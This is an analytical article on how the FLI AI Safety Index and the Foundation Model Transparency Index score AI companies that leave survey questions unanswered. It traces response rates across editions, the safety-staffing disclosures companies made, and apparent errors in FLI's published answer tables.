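# Company surveys in AI safety indices and the scoring of missing answers

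## What the two indices ask companies and how they turn evidence into scores

Several organisations grade AI companies on how safely and how openly they work. Part of their evidence comes from questionnaires, which companies may answer in full, in part or not at all. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from advanced technology, e-mailed such a questionnaire to the AI developers it was about to grade. FLI asked each company to describe its technical safety teams and give the approximate number of researchers and engineers on them in full-time equivalents (FTEs; one FTE is one person working full time). In the answers printed in FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a figure, which was "10+".

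FLI graded nine companies that summer, eight of them without a headcount. Some of the eight may employ hundreds of safety researchers and others hardly any, but a blank answer doesn't show which. Whoever compiles the grades must still decide whether to count the blank against the company, fill it from another source, or drop the question, and that decision can change the company's rank.

This problem has come up repeatedly in two indices whose published methods are detailed enough to study it. FLI's AI Safety Index is a report card in which outside experts grade AI companies from A+ to F. Its editions came out in December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) scores developers on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie products such as chatbots. According to Stanford CRFM's *The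 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers at Stanford, the MIT Media Lab and Princeton created it. Its editions came out in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

### Why the index makers ask at all

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gets most of its evidence from desk research on public sources. Its staff collect the technical documents that accompany new models, research papers, company policies, interviews with executives, press reports and outside benchmark results. This evidence is limited because companies choose what to disclose. FLI concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. For example, it cannot assess how much companies spend on cybersecurity to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model), because they so rarely disclose it.

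A questionnaire can provide some information that desk research misses, such as the details of a whistleblowing policy that only a company's staff can read. Meta told FLI in 2026 that it has such a policy, which is available to all personnel and summarised for outsiders in its code of conduct. In the survey, Meta also supplied the policy's list of protected persons, which desk research would not have found. For the first edition, described in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), FLI already wanted the survey to gather information on safety structures, processes and plans that companies had not yet made public.

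A company's survey answers are its own account of what it does. FLI cannot check individual claims and assumes that official statements are truthful. A returned questionnaire therefore gives outsiders more information about the company's practices, but much less assurance than an audit would.

### From the e-mail to the grade: Summer 2026

FLI chose its nine companies partly from a public leaderboard of AI models as it stood on 11 April 2026. It e-mailed them the survey on 20 April. On 3 June FLI stopped collecting evidence and sent what it had to its reviewers, so companies had at most a little over six weeks to submit answers that could count. The results came out in July.

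The file consisted of the survey results and grading sheets. The sheets covered 37 indicators, which are single items of evidence, such as whether a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its models. FLI sorted the indicators into six domains: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10). For each indicator, the sheets listed what FLI knew about each company and highlighted the survey answers. They also described what each letter grade should mean in absolute terms, so that reviewers would not simply rank the companies against one another.

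Seven reviewers graded the companies, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. Each reviewer graded the domains that matched their expertise, giving each company one letter grade per domain. The Future of Life Institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base half of the Governance and Accountability grade on whistleblowing protection while another barely considered it.

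Because reviewers grade domains, a blank under one indicator never receives its own score. Each reviewer sees it alongside the other evidence and decides how to weigh it. FLI also keeps the individual grades confidential, so an outsider who reads every answer and every final score still cannot work out how a particular blank affected the result. Evidence about staffing does affect the grades. Reviewers raised Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly in Safety Frameworks because both have dedicated safety teams. But outsiders cannot tell how much a headcount would have added for them or for any other company.

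One indicator in Information Sharing directly records whether a company returned FLI's survey, but the reviewers still decide how much a missing response matters.

### The grade scale and the averages

FLI converts letters to numbers on the grade-point scale that American universities use:

| A+ | A | A- | B+ | B | B- | C+ | C | C- | D+ | D | D- | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
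| 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

A grade step, the distance between neighbouring grades, is 0.3 or 0.4 points, except for the step from D- to F, which is 0.7. That step therefore lowers a score about twice as much as any other, which matters for companies that reviewers have little information about.

Two averages follow. Write *g* for the number that reviewer *r* gives company *c* in domain *d*, and *n* for the number of reviewers who graded the company in that domain. The domain score *D* and the overall score *S* are then

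$$D_{c,d}=\frac{1}{n_{c,d}}\sum_{r} g_{r,c,d} \qquad\qquad S_c=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6} D_{c,d}$$

Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it contains. If a reviewer weighed indicators evenly within each domain, one indicator in Existential Safety would account for 1/24 of that reviewer's overall score, and one in Information Sharing for 1/60. A missing answer can therefore lower the overall score more in a domain with few indicators than in one with many. If every reviewer lowered a company's grade in one domain by one step of 0.3, its overall score would fall by 0.05. If they all lowered it from D- to F, the overall score would fall by about 0.12.

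FLI then converts the averages back into letters. Its report gives no rounding rule, but the scorecard is consistent with rounding down, where a company gets the highest letter whose value it has fully reached. Z.ai received a D- for a score of 0.88, which is closer to a D. The American developer xAI scored 0.65, 0.05 short of a D-, and failed. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C on the scorecard, as rounding down would give, but a C+ in the results text. Converting scores to letters also loses detail. Anthropic received C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+ in the six domains, and the values of those letters average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66 because the unrounded domain scores were higher.

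For the same reason, an F on the scorecard is not necessarily a zero. The French company Mistral has five Fs and a D-. If all five Fs were zeros, its overall score would be below 0.17, but it is 0.33, so at least one reviewer must have given it more than an F in a domain where its average is an F. The numbers are therefore safer to use than the letters for the rest of the discussion.

### What the questionnaire looks like

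The first survey had 85 questions in seven categories (cybersecurity, governance, transparency, risk assessment, risk mitigation, current harms and existential safety). The questions were a mix of yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended. Fewer than half of the companies gave what the Future of Life Institute called substantial answers.

Since 2025 the survey has had about 34 questions. The 2026 report gives the total as both 35 and 34, and the questionnaire's section headings add up to 34. Sixteen questions, nearly half the survey, are about whistleblowing. Six cover testing by outsiders before a model's release, three cover the use of new models inside the company, and nine cover safety practices, frameworks and teams. Staff numbers come up in one part of one question, and funding for safety work has no section of its own.

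Most questions are multiple-choice. One exception is the staffing question, which asks for each team's name, mission and technical FTEs, counting each person only under their main team. A safety lead can tick a box about a whistleblowing hotline in seconds, but a headcount takes longer because somebody has to decide who counts as a safety researcher and somebody else probably has to approve the figure.

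The terms of the Future of Life Institute's survey make that approval harder to get. Respondents receive a personal link that they can share with colleagues, and they may skip any question that would be difficult or inconvenient to answer. The institute tells them to leave out confidential information because it plans to publish all responses in full after grading, so a company cannot give reviewers a number in confidence. If a company considers the size of its safety staff a trade secret or an awkward comparison with its rivals, the instructions allow it to leave the answer blank. This is a plausible reason for some of the blanks, though the companies have not explained them.

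An empty cell in the published table can mean that a question did not apply to the company, that the company had already reported the information, or that it declined to answer. Z.ai stated in 2026 that it had commissioned no independent tests of its model before release, so the form skipped the follow-up questions on how long the testers had access and whether they could publish. Z.ai and Google DeepMind both chose "No changes since last year" at the start of the whistleblowing section, which skipped the rest of it. Choosing "Prefer not to answer" there also leaves the rest of the section blank.

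### The FMTI's hundred indicators

The FMTI is simpler to score. It consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a developer's score is the number it satisfies:

$$S_c=\sum_{i=1}^{100} x_{c,i}, \qquad x_{c,i}\in\{0,1\}$$

Every indicator comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 indicators on the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its distribution and use. A typical indicator is whether the developer discloses the amount of computing power used in the final training run. None of the resource indicators' definitions requires companies to disclose the number of safety staff. The closest indicators cover how the company organises the employees who build and deploy the model, how it divides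 computing power among its teams and what the model cost.

The team has changed how it collects evidence with each edition. In 2023 the researchers compiled public information on ten companies, scored it and sent the scores to the companies for rebuttal. In 2024 they asked each developer to submit a transparency report, a document setting out its practices indicator by indicator, and 14 did. In 2025 they contacted 23 companies with the same request and scored 13, but had to gather the information themselves for six of those.

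Unlike an answer to an ordinary questionnaire, a sufficiently specific answer in a transparency report satisfies the indicator itself, because the index measures public disclosure and the team publishes the report. In 2024, companies published new information in their reports on an average of 16.6 indicators. Wan and colleagues attribute much of that year's rise in the mean score, from 37 to 58, to these disclosures.

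A blank therefore means different things in the two indices. The FMTI measures disclosure, so if a developer says nothing about its training compute in its report or anywhere else, a zero on that indicator is correct. The remaining risk is that the team overlooked public information. FLI mostly assesses what companies do. An empty answer to the staffing question doesn't show how many safety staff a company has, so a low grade for the blank is a guess about the company's conduct. A blankLowers an FMTI score by one point out of 100, but how much it lowers an FLI grade is unknown.

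Some raters avoid the difficulty by sending no questionnaire, among them SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in risk management that rates companies' published safety frameworks.

### Kinds of missing answer, and what a scorer can do with them

Company non-response, which survey researchers call unit non-response, means that a company returns no questionnaire or report. Question non-response, which they call item non-response, means that a company returns the form but leaves a question blank or does not give the information requested. For example, when asked about staffing in 2026, OpenAI listed its safety teams and named the two people who lead them but gave no headcount.

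A scorer has more evidence when a company returns most of the form, because the other answers offer some clue to the missing one. When a company sends nothing, the scorer has only desk research, which may turn up almost nothing if the company also publishes little.

Zero scoring gives a missing answer the lowest possible value. Imputation replaces it with an estimate, such as the average of peer companies' answers or the company's own answer from the year before. Omission leaves the unanswered question, or the company that didn't respond, out of the calculation.

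Suppose a domain has four equally weighted indicators and a company earns a B, a C and a B on three of them, with the fourth blank. If the scorer counts the blank as zero, the company averages 8 divided by 4, or 2.0. If the scorer fills in the peer average for that indicator, say a D, the company averages 2.25. If the scorer drops the indicator, the company averages 8 divided by 3, or 2.67. Rounded down on FLI's scale, these averages become a C, a C and a C+.

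## Which companies answered in each edition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) surveyed six companies for its first index in 2024. xAI and Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, answered the questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only referred FLI to material they had already published. According to FLI, OpenAI decided not to support the project.

FLI's reports on the three later editions name the companies that submitted a response and those that did not. In the table below, "answered" means a company returned the questionnaire, however many questions it skipped. A dash means FLI did not grade the company in that edition.

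| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| xAI | Answered | Answered | Answered | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Declined | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Anthropic | Links only | Nothing | Answered | Answered |
| Google DeepMind | Links only | Nothing | Answered | Answered |
| Meta | Links only | Nothing | Nothing | Answered |
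| DeepSeek | – | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mistral | – | – | – | Nothing |
| **Response rate** | **2 of 6 (33%)** | **3 of 7 (43%)** | **5 of 8 (63%)** | **5 of 9 (56%)** |

Z.ai is the only company that has answered every survey. xAI had also answered every one until 2026. OpenAI declined the first survey and has answered all of them since. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have never answered. The July 2026 edition is the latest listed on the Future of Life Institute's website.

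Treating links as a non-answer is strict, but it seems right for a survey meant to find out what companies have not published. FLI's staff were already collecting public documents, so a list of links saved them some searching but gave the reviewers little new information. Zhipu AI did provide new information in 2024, when it reported that it uses watermarks to help people identify AI-generated content. FLI could not find this practice documented on the company's website.

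### FLI's press release and the word "participating"

*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), FLI's press release for the December 2025 edition, lists all eight graded companies as "participating", including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which had returned no survey answers. FLI chooses which companies to grade and does not need their consent, so a company can be listed as participating without having answered the survey.

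The subheading of the same release is more accurate. According to the subheading, five leading companies took part in the survey "for the first time". Five did take part, but only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new. OpenAI had answered in July 2025, and xAI and Z.ai had answered both earlier surveys. Perhaps Cumming meant, correctly, that no earlier survey had received as many as five responses.

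### Whether participation has grown

Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads FLI, was pleased with the response in 2026. He told Axios that more than half of the companies had taken part, whereas at first there had been little or no interest. "It shows that they care," he said in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

His comparison of the first and last surveys is broadly correct, since the response rate rose from 33% to 56%, though "little or no interest" understates the first round, in which two companies answered the survey and three others replied without answering it. All of the growth came in 2025, but between the last two editions the number of respondents stayed at five and the rate fell from 63% to 56%.

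The rate fell because FLI added Mistral, which sent nothing. If FLI had graded the same eight companies as before, the rate would have stayed at 63%, since Meta began to answer just as xAI stopped. The fall therefore doesn't mean that companies were losing interest overall. Percentages are unreliable with so few companies, because one company's decision moved the rate by 17 points in 2024 and by 11 in 2026.

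Of the six companies that FLI has graded in all four editions, two (33%) answered the survey in December 2024, three (50%) in July 2025, and five (83%) in each of the last two editions. The three companies that FLI added later have had six chances to answer between them and have never done so. Tegmark's claim therefore holds up well for the original six companies but not for the three added later.

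It also depends on not counting a list of links as an answer. If such lists counted, the first survey would have had a response rate of 83%, which no later edition has matched. FLI would then have had five respondents and lost three of them in July 2025, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered the next survey and Meta answered in 2026.

It is unclear why more companies answered in 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had cut the survey from 85 questions to 34 before the July edition, which presumably helped, but only one additional company answered that time. The larger increase came in the December edition, for which FLI asked the same questions and reports allowing slightly less time (13 to 31 October, compared with 28 May to 17 June). Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered the December survey after not answering the July one.

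FLI publicly encourages companies to answer its survey. In December 2025 it listed completing the survey as a sign of progress for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and recommended that Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud complete it too. Meta answered the next survey, but the other two did not. This is weak evidence that the encouragement works, since Meta may have had other reasons for answering.

Even a company that cared only about its grade would have a reason to answer the survey. Returning it is itself an indicator in the index, and in 2024 FLI deducted a grade step from companies that did not engage with it. Answering therefore may not show that companies care, despite Tegmark's remark that it does. Tegmark also told Axios that the survey was affecting discussions inside companies, which may be true, but a response rate can't confirm it.

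### Returned questionnaires with large gaps

The count of five respondents in 2026 conceals how much of the form each of them filled in. Z.ai has the best record of returning surveys, but its answers on whistleblowing and outside testing let it skip 21 of this one's 35 questions. (The printed questionnaire has seven questions on outside testing under a heading that promises six, which probably explains why FLI gives the total as both 35 and 34.)

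OpenAI answered at much greater length. It named the organisations that had tested its model and described what access they had and which of them it pays or has other ties to. Google DeepMind, like Z.ai, skipped the whistleblowing questions, but it gave details about its outside testers, including that it pays them and that the payment does not depend on their conclusions.

Anthropic and Meta, two of the four companies that reported outside testing, disclosed less about it. Anthropic named the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as a tester of its model's cyber capabilities and linked to its published documents for the rest. Meta named eight organisations, including Apollo Research, which tested whether the model would deceive its developers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had revised its questions on outside testing that year to find out how independent the testers were, but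 both companies left that question blank in the survey answers FLI printed.

All five companies can still count as respondents. But company non-response and question non-response need separate counts, because a company can return every survey and still answer few of the questions.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The FMTI has no response rate for 2023 because developers could only contest scores the team had already given them. In 2024 the team asked 19 developers for a transparency report and received 14, a rate of 74%. In 2025 Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies and received seven, or 30%.

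The next table groups companies with the same record. "Scored" means the team scored the company from public information without requesting a report. "No report" means the team scored the company although it had submitted nothing. A dash means the company was not scored.

| Companies | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Scored | Report | Report |
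| IBM, Writer | – | Report | Report |
| Anthropic | Scored | Report | No report |
| Mistral | – | Report | No report |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI | – | – | No report |
| Hugging Face, Stability AI | Scored | Report | – |
| Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft | – | Report | – |
| Cohere, Inflection | Scored | – | – |
| **Reports received** | **None requested** | **14 of 19 (74%)** | **7 of 23 (30%)** |

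Hugging Face's report in 2024 was a joint one with the software company ServiceNow, for a model from their BigCode project.

The number of companies that submitted reports fell from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025, even though the FMTI team asked more companies. All seven had also submitted in 2024. Of the seven that dropped out, the team still scored Anthropic and Mistral, using information it gathered itself. The other five do not appear in the 2025 edition.

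The number of companies contacted is a better denominator for participation than the number scored, which can make participation look too high. Seven of the 13 companies with a score in 2025 had submitted a report, which is 54% and looks close to FLI's figures. But 16 companies had sent nothing, and the team scored six of them and left out ten. If it had scored only the companies that submitted, as it did in 2024, the same calculation would give 100%. FLI avoids this problem because it grades every company it surveys, whether or not the company answers.

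### The same company in both indices

Company participation in the two indices moved in opposite directions during 2025, partly because they cover different companies. The FMTI includes firms such as IBM and Writer that FLI has never graded. Companies in both indices also often treat them differently.

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) both published an edition in December 2025, and seven companies appear in both. OpenAI and Google answered FLI's survey and sent the FMTI a report, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did neither. The other three responded to only one index. Anthropic and xAI answered FLI's survey but sent the FMTI no report, and Meta sent the FMTI a report but did not answer FLI's survey.

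Meta's record is the clearest example. It submitted a report to the FMTI in both years the team requested one. Over the same period, it sent FLI only links the first time and nothing the next two times. It first returned an FLI survey in 2026. Someone reading FLI's list of respondents in December 2025 would have concluded that Meta does not answer such requests, though it had just given the FMTI team a report covering 100 indicators.

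In 2024, Anthropic submitted a report for the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) but sent the Future of Life Institute (FLI) links instead of survey answers. By the time it began answering FLI's survey, it had stopped submitting FMTI reports. It answered FLI again in 2026. Mistral submitted an FMTI report in 2024 but not in 2025, and it did not answer when FLI surveyed it.

Workload and secrecy might explain Anthropic's choice. A transparency report on 100 indicators takes more effort than a mostly multiple-choice survey, and it covers training data and computing power, which companies may want to keep from competitors. These reasons can't be the whole explanation, because in December 2025 Meta completed the transparency report but not the survey.

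Whether a company answers may also depend on who is asking. Axios points out that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers share those concerns. A company that opposes FLI's politics might be more willing to send a report to a university. But no company has publicly given this reason, and Anthropic does not appear to have explained why it answered one index and not the other.

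### The reasons companies have given

FLI's reports give almost no reasons why companies did or did not answer the survey. They record that OpenAI refused in 2024 and that xAI missed the survey for the first time in 2026, but they explain neither. They also do not explain why Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta changed their minds. Tegmark's view that the companies care is his own interpretation.

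The only available explanation for the missing answers from DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud is a general one from FLI. In its July 2025 report, FLI cautioned that self-governance and information-sharing are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies have less reason to regulate themselves because the state already regulates generative AI. These conditions may well discourage companies from answering a foreign survey, but Z.ai works under the same regulations and has answered all four surveys. Z.ai also seems unusually sympathetic to FLI's aims. Its chief executive signed FLI's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, and the leaders of the other graded companies did not.

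Of the companies that did not answer the survey, only Mistral has commented at any length, and its comments were about its grade. Tegmark told the news agency AFP that FLI had contacted the company "many, many times", according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral told AFP that the index does not suit its approach to developing models. It told Axios that FLI penalises open models, which customers can download and modify, because customers decide which safety controls to add.

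This objection is to how FLI grades. Mistral did not give it as a reason for ignoring the survey, and it would be a poor one. Z.ai also publishes open models and still answered. Nearly half of FLI's questions are about whistleblowing, which a company can describe however it releases its models. Mistral could also have used the survey to explain which safety controls it leaves to customers, and FLI would have shown the reviewers that explanation.

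The questionnaire FLI printed in 2026 still lists the models from the previous edition and has no entry for Mistral, which FLI was grading for the first time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered for their newer models instead. Mistral may have received a corrected form, and it has not complained about the one it received.

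## What companies that answered disclosed about safety staff and money

A company can return FLI's questionnaire and still withhold the facts that reviewers most lack. Answers about safety resourcing, meaning the staff, money and computing power a company devotes to safety work, are a good way to check whether it did. FLI's staffing question is one of the few that call for a number, so readers can easily see whether a company gave one.

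### What counts as safety staff

In its survey for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute puts the question to companies with at least one team "focused primarily on technical AI safety research". Its examples of such research include scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check), mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), AI control (limiting the damage a model could do if it tried to misbehave), risk modelling, and tests of dangerous capabilities and alignment.

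Only researchers and research engineers count towards a team's full-time equivalents (FTEs). Each person counts once, so a company can't inflate its total by listing the same engineer under two projects.

The question's scope is less clear than its counting rule. FLI's examples are nearly all research topics, but in its instructions on missions, FLI tells companies to distinguish forward-looking research from "immediate product safety", such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). A company with 200 engineers working on content filters and five researchers could therefore reasonably report either 205 or 5. Readers could not tell which staff it had counted without the mission description.

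FLI doesn't ask for total staff either. Ten safety researchers are a large share of a company with 100 technical employees and a tiny share of one with 5,000.

### The answers in July 2026

Z.ai's "10+" referred to a team called the Safety Center, which the company said works on immediate product safety, including jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers (programs that detect harmful content) and an online safety controller. None of this is on FLI's list of research topics, so the only headcount in that edition doesn't show whether Z.ai employs anyone to do the research the question is about.

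OpenAI listed eight "subteams and projects", including Preparedness, dangerous capability evaluations and two kinds of interpretability. The list mixes teams with projects, so it doesn't show how many teams OpenAI has. Anthropic wrote that it had multiple teams, listed their areas of work as alignment science, interpretability, a frontier red team, safeguards "and more", and linked to pages about them. Meta named two teams, one for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment and one for AI security. It linked to a safety report on its Muse Spark model but didn't describe either team's mission.

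FLI prints no answer from Google DeepMind, which appears to have left the question blank, although it answered the question just before and the two just after. FLI may instead have omitted the answer by mistake, since the same page has at least one answer in the wrong column.

### The same question in 2025

xAI gave the most complete answer in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). It reported three full-time-equivalent staff on a team that combined forward-looking research with work on jailbreaks and classifiers, and one on product safety. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, replied that the matter was confidential. OpenAI wrote one sentence saying that it had multiple teams.

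Five months later, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Z.ai did report 20 to 30 FTEs across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, but preferred not to describe their missions. Post-training refines a trained model's behaviour, and much of it has nothing to do with safety, so some of these staff may have been working on making the model more useful.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave almost the same answers in December 2025 as in 2026, when OpenAI's list added only Preparedness. xAI and Google DeepMind both seem to have left the question blank in December 2025, though Google DeepMind also seems to have skipped the neighbouring questions.

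The table includes the 2024 answers to an earlier version of the question. "Words only" means a company described or named its teams without giving a number. "No survey" means the company didn't return the questionnaire.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 50 | Refused | 20–30 | 10+ |
| xAI | None yet | 4 | Blank | No survey |
| OpenAI | No survey | Words only | Words only | Words only |
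| Anthropic | No survey | No survey | Words only | Words only |
| Google DeepMind | No survey | No survey | Blank | Blank |
| Meta | No survey | No survey | No survey | Words only |
| **Numbers given, of surveys returned** | **2 of 2** | **1 of 3** | **1 of 5** | **1 of 5** |

The bottom row counts xAI's "none yet" as a number, since it amounts to zero.

The apparent four-fifths drop in Z.ai's safety staff in under two years may not be real, because the company counted different teams each time and its latest figure is only a lower limit. A staff of 25, for example, would fit both "20–30" and "10+".

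In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI "rebuild lost safety team capacity". OpenAI gave no headcount then and has given none since, so readers can't tell from its survey answers whether it followed the recommendation.

### Resources in the 2024 survey

The first survey had much more on this subject, with eight questions about staff, budgets or other resources. One was about the number of researchers working on watermarks for AI-generated content. The table shows how Zhipu AI and xAI, the two respondents that year, answered the other seven, as the Future of Life Institute published them.

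| What FLI asked for | Zhipu AI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity experts on frontier AI, February 2024 (FTE) | 50 | 0 |
| Budget for outside penetration tests, 2023 | 200,000 RMB, and 200,000 RMB for physical tests | Blank |
| Staff and time for internal penetration tests, 2023 | 5 people, 4 weeks in total | Blank |
| Resources of any body that reviews the release of models | "NO" | "Not E's style" |
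| Size of any internal audit team for risk management | "NO" | No team described |
| Size of safety teams (technical FTE) | 50 | None yet, interviews starting |
| Share of technical staff on a safety team | 5% | Blank |

FLI's table has only one set of answers about penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems, and only one answer on the share of technical staff. All of these answers appear to be Zhipu AI's.

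Zhipu AI's two answers of 50 probably refer to the same people, in which case adding them would count everyone twice. The company reported 50 cybersecurity experts, and later in the form it described its safety team as an "Information Security Center" of 50 people. One monitored networks, one worked on compliance and 48 controlled the content its models produce. If the two groups are the same, only two of the cybersecurity experts worked on security in the usual sense, and perhaps none did safety research of the kind FLI now asks about.

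The 5% figure shows safety staff as a share of technical staff. If it refers to the same 50 people, Zhipu AI had about 1,000 technical staff. FLI dropped the question about this percentage when it shortened the survey in 2025, and no question since then has related safety staff to company size.

xAI's answers were informal but revealing. Asked about its audit team, the respondent, who gave his name as Dan, wrote that he looks around and goes to various meetings to see what is happening. That is not a headcount, but it is a clearer account of how xAI oversaw its risks than many of the polished answers in later editions.

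FLI also measured effort by asking how long companies had consulted leading experts on particular risks. Zhipu AI reported more than 200 hours on manipulation and political influence, and fewer than 200 each on cyberattacks and discrimination. It had consulted no one about biological or chemical weapons, or about models acting autonomously. xAI had consulted no one on any of the six risks.

The form had a separate field for the number of cybersecurity experts, and both companies filled it in. In the current survey, the headcount is the last of three items that companies write out in their own words, so a company can give a long answer and leave out the headcount. Two companies are too few to prove that the layout matters, but a separate field would at least make the omission obvious.

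### Money and computing power

Zhipu AI is the only company known to have given a sum when FLI asked for one. It reported a budget of 200,000 RMB for penetration tests, roughly $28,000 at the exchange rates of the time. FLI has not asked for a budget in any edition since.

OpenAI volunteered some much larger sums in 2026. Answering the question about its plan for keeping advanced AI controllable, it wrote that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, had made an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing disease and "technical solutions to AI resilience". The foundation had promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within 12 months. In the comments at the end of the form, OpenAI added that it had budgeted $2 million for grants to outside researchers studying AI and mental health.

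OpenAI did not disclose in these answers what it spends on its own safety teams. The $25 billion is the foundation's money and covers both medicine and AI resilience, with no split given between them. The $2 million goes to people outside the company. A reviewer could easily get the impression from these answers that OpenAI has a very large safety budget.

No edition of the survey has a question about computing power for safety work. This is surprising because the Future of Life Institute described a dispute over it in its 2024 evidence. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a specific amount of computing power to Superalignment, its project on controlling future AI systems. The project's two leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left in 2024. Leike complained that OpenAI's leadership had denied the team access to computing power, and OpenAI soon disbanded the team. A headcount taken shortly before would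 have shown a fully staffed team, but not the shortage Leike described.

The FMTI doesn't fill the gap, because its closest indicator covers only how a developer divides its computing power among its teams.

### Five ways to leave a question unanswered

The simplest way to withhold a staffing figure is to skip the question. A skipped staffing question is especially hard to interpret because FLI asks it only of companies with a safety research team, so a company without one would be right to leave it blank. When xAI gave no answer in December 2025, it may have been unwilling to repeat the figure it had given in July, or it may no longer have had the team. Reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI in 2026, but by then the company had stopped returning the survey.

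An open refusal is more informative because it shows that the company understood the question and decided against answering, as Zhipu AI did when it called its staffing confidential. The "Prefer not to answer" option for whistleblowing reveals less, since it covers the whole section and readers can't tell which questions the company objected to. The staffing question has no such option, so companies have to write their own refusals. Zhipu AI did this repeatedly in 2024, when it replied "Not convenient to disclose" to questions about its board's powers and its tests for dangerous capabilities.

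For whistleblowing, companies could also choose "No changes since last year". This answer is only as complete as the previous year's, so the reader has to find the earlier edition and check. An incomplete answer can look like a routine update. FLI also can't tell whether somebody reviewed last year's answers or just wanted to save time.

A link can be better than a typed answer when it leads straight to the information, as OpenAI's link to its whistleblowing policy does. It is less helpful when FLI asks for a number and the company links to a general page about its research, because FLI staff or a reviewer grading nine companies must then search the page for a figure that may not be there. Anthropic also answered with links when FLI asked which emergency measures it had in place. It ticked "Other" and referred readers to three sources without selecting any of the listed measures.

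Descriptions are the hardest to classify because they answer only part of the question. OpenAI's list shows which problems its staff work on and names the two leaders responsible, but not whether each project has two people or 50. Marking the answer as complete would give OpenAI credit for a number it withheld, while marking it as blank would ignore the parts it did answer. Scoring the name, the mission and the headcount separately would be fairer. By that measure, OpenAI gave the names and at least part of the missions in 2026, Meta gave only the names, and Z.ai gave all three, if "10+" counts as a number.

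### Errors in the published answers

FLI's 2026 tables contain at least one apparent mistake. FLI asked whether each company released the same version of its latest model that went through the final safety tests. The answer in OpenAI's column is that the company made further changes, but the explanation refers to "3.1 Pro" and "3.0 Pro", which are versions of Google's Gemini. Identical text appears in Google DeepMind's column, so FLI almost certainly copied Google DeepMind's answer into both.

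The mistake matters because it replaces an answer with a less favourable one. In December 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it released the version it tested, so a reader of the 2026 table would think the company had since changed its practice. OpenAI's actual answer for 2026 is missing, so this cell should count as missing data even though it contains text.

The whistleblowing section may contain a second error. Under the question about who oversees whistleblowing, the column that seems to be Anthropic's has a paragraph about Meta's policy and Chief AI Officer. Meta's column has only the word "Other" and a request for details. FLI may have swapped the two companies' answers, though the layout leaves some doubt.

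It is unclear whether the reviewers saw these mistakes. FLI gave them the survey results before publishing the report, and the errors could have arisen at either stage. The staffing answers appear to be in the right columns, because OpenAI's answer lists the same two leaders as in the previous edition, and the links in Anthropic's and Meta's answers lead to those companies' own websites.

### Why a returned survey is a poor measure of disclosure

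Companies have returned 13 questionnaires since FLI introduced the current staffing question in July 2025. They gave a headcount in three, answered the question only in words in six, apparently left it blank in three, and refused to answer it in one. A record of who returned the survey does not show these differences.

The number of respondents rose from two to five, but the number reporting the size of their safety staff fell from two to one, and none of the additional respondents gave a figure. Companies may have become more open on other questions. Anthropic, for example, supplied a detailed account of its whistleblowing protections in 2026.

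Whether a company disclosed its staffing also has little relation to its grade. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose safety teams attract the most attention, have taken the top three places in every edition, but none of them has ever given FLI a headcount. Only Z.ai and xAI have. The top three still publish far more about their models and tests, so the headcounts don't make Z.ai and xAI safer or more transparent overall.

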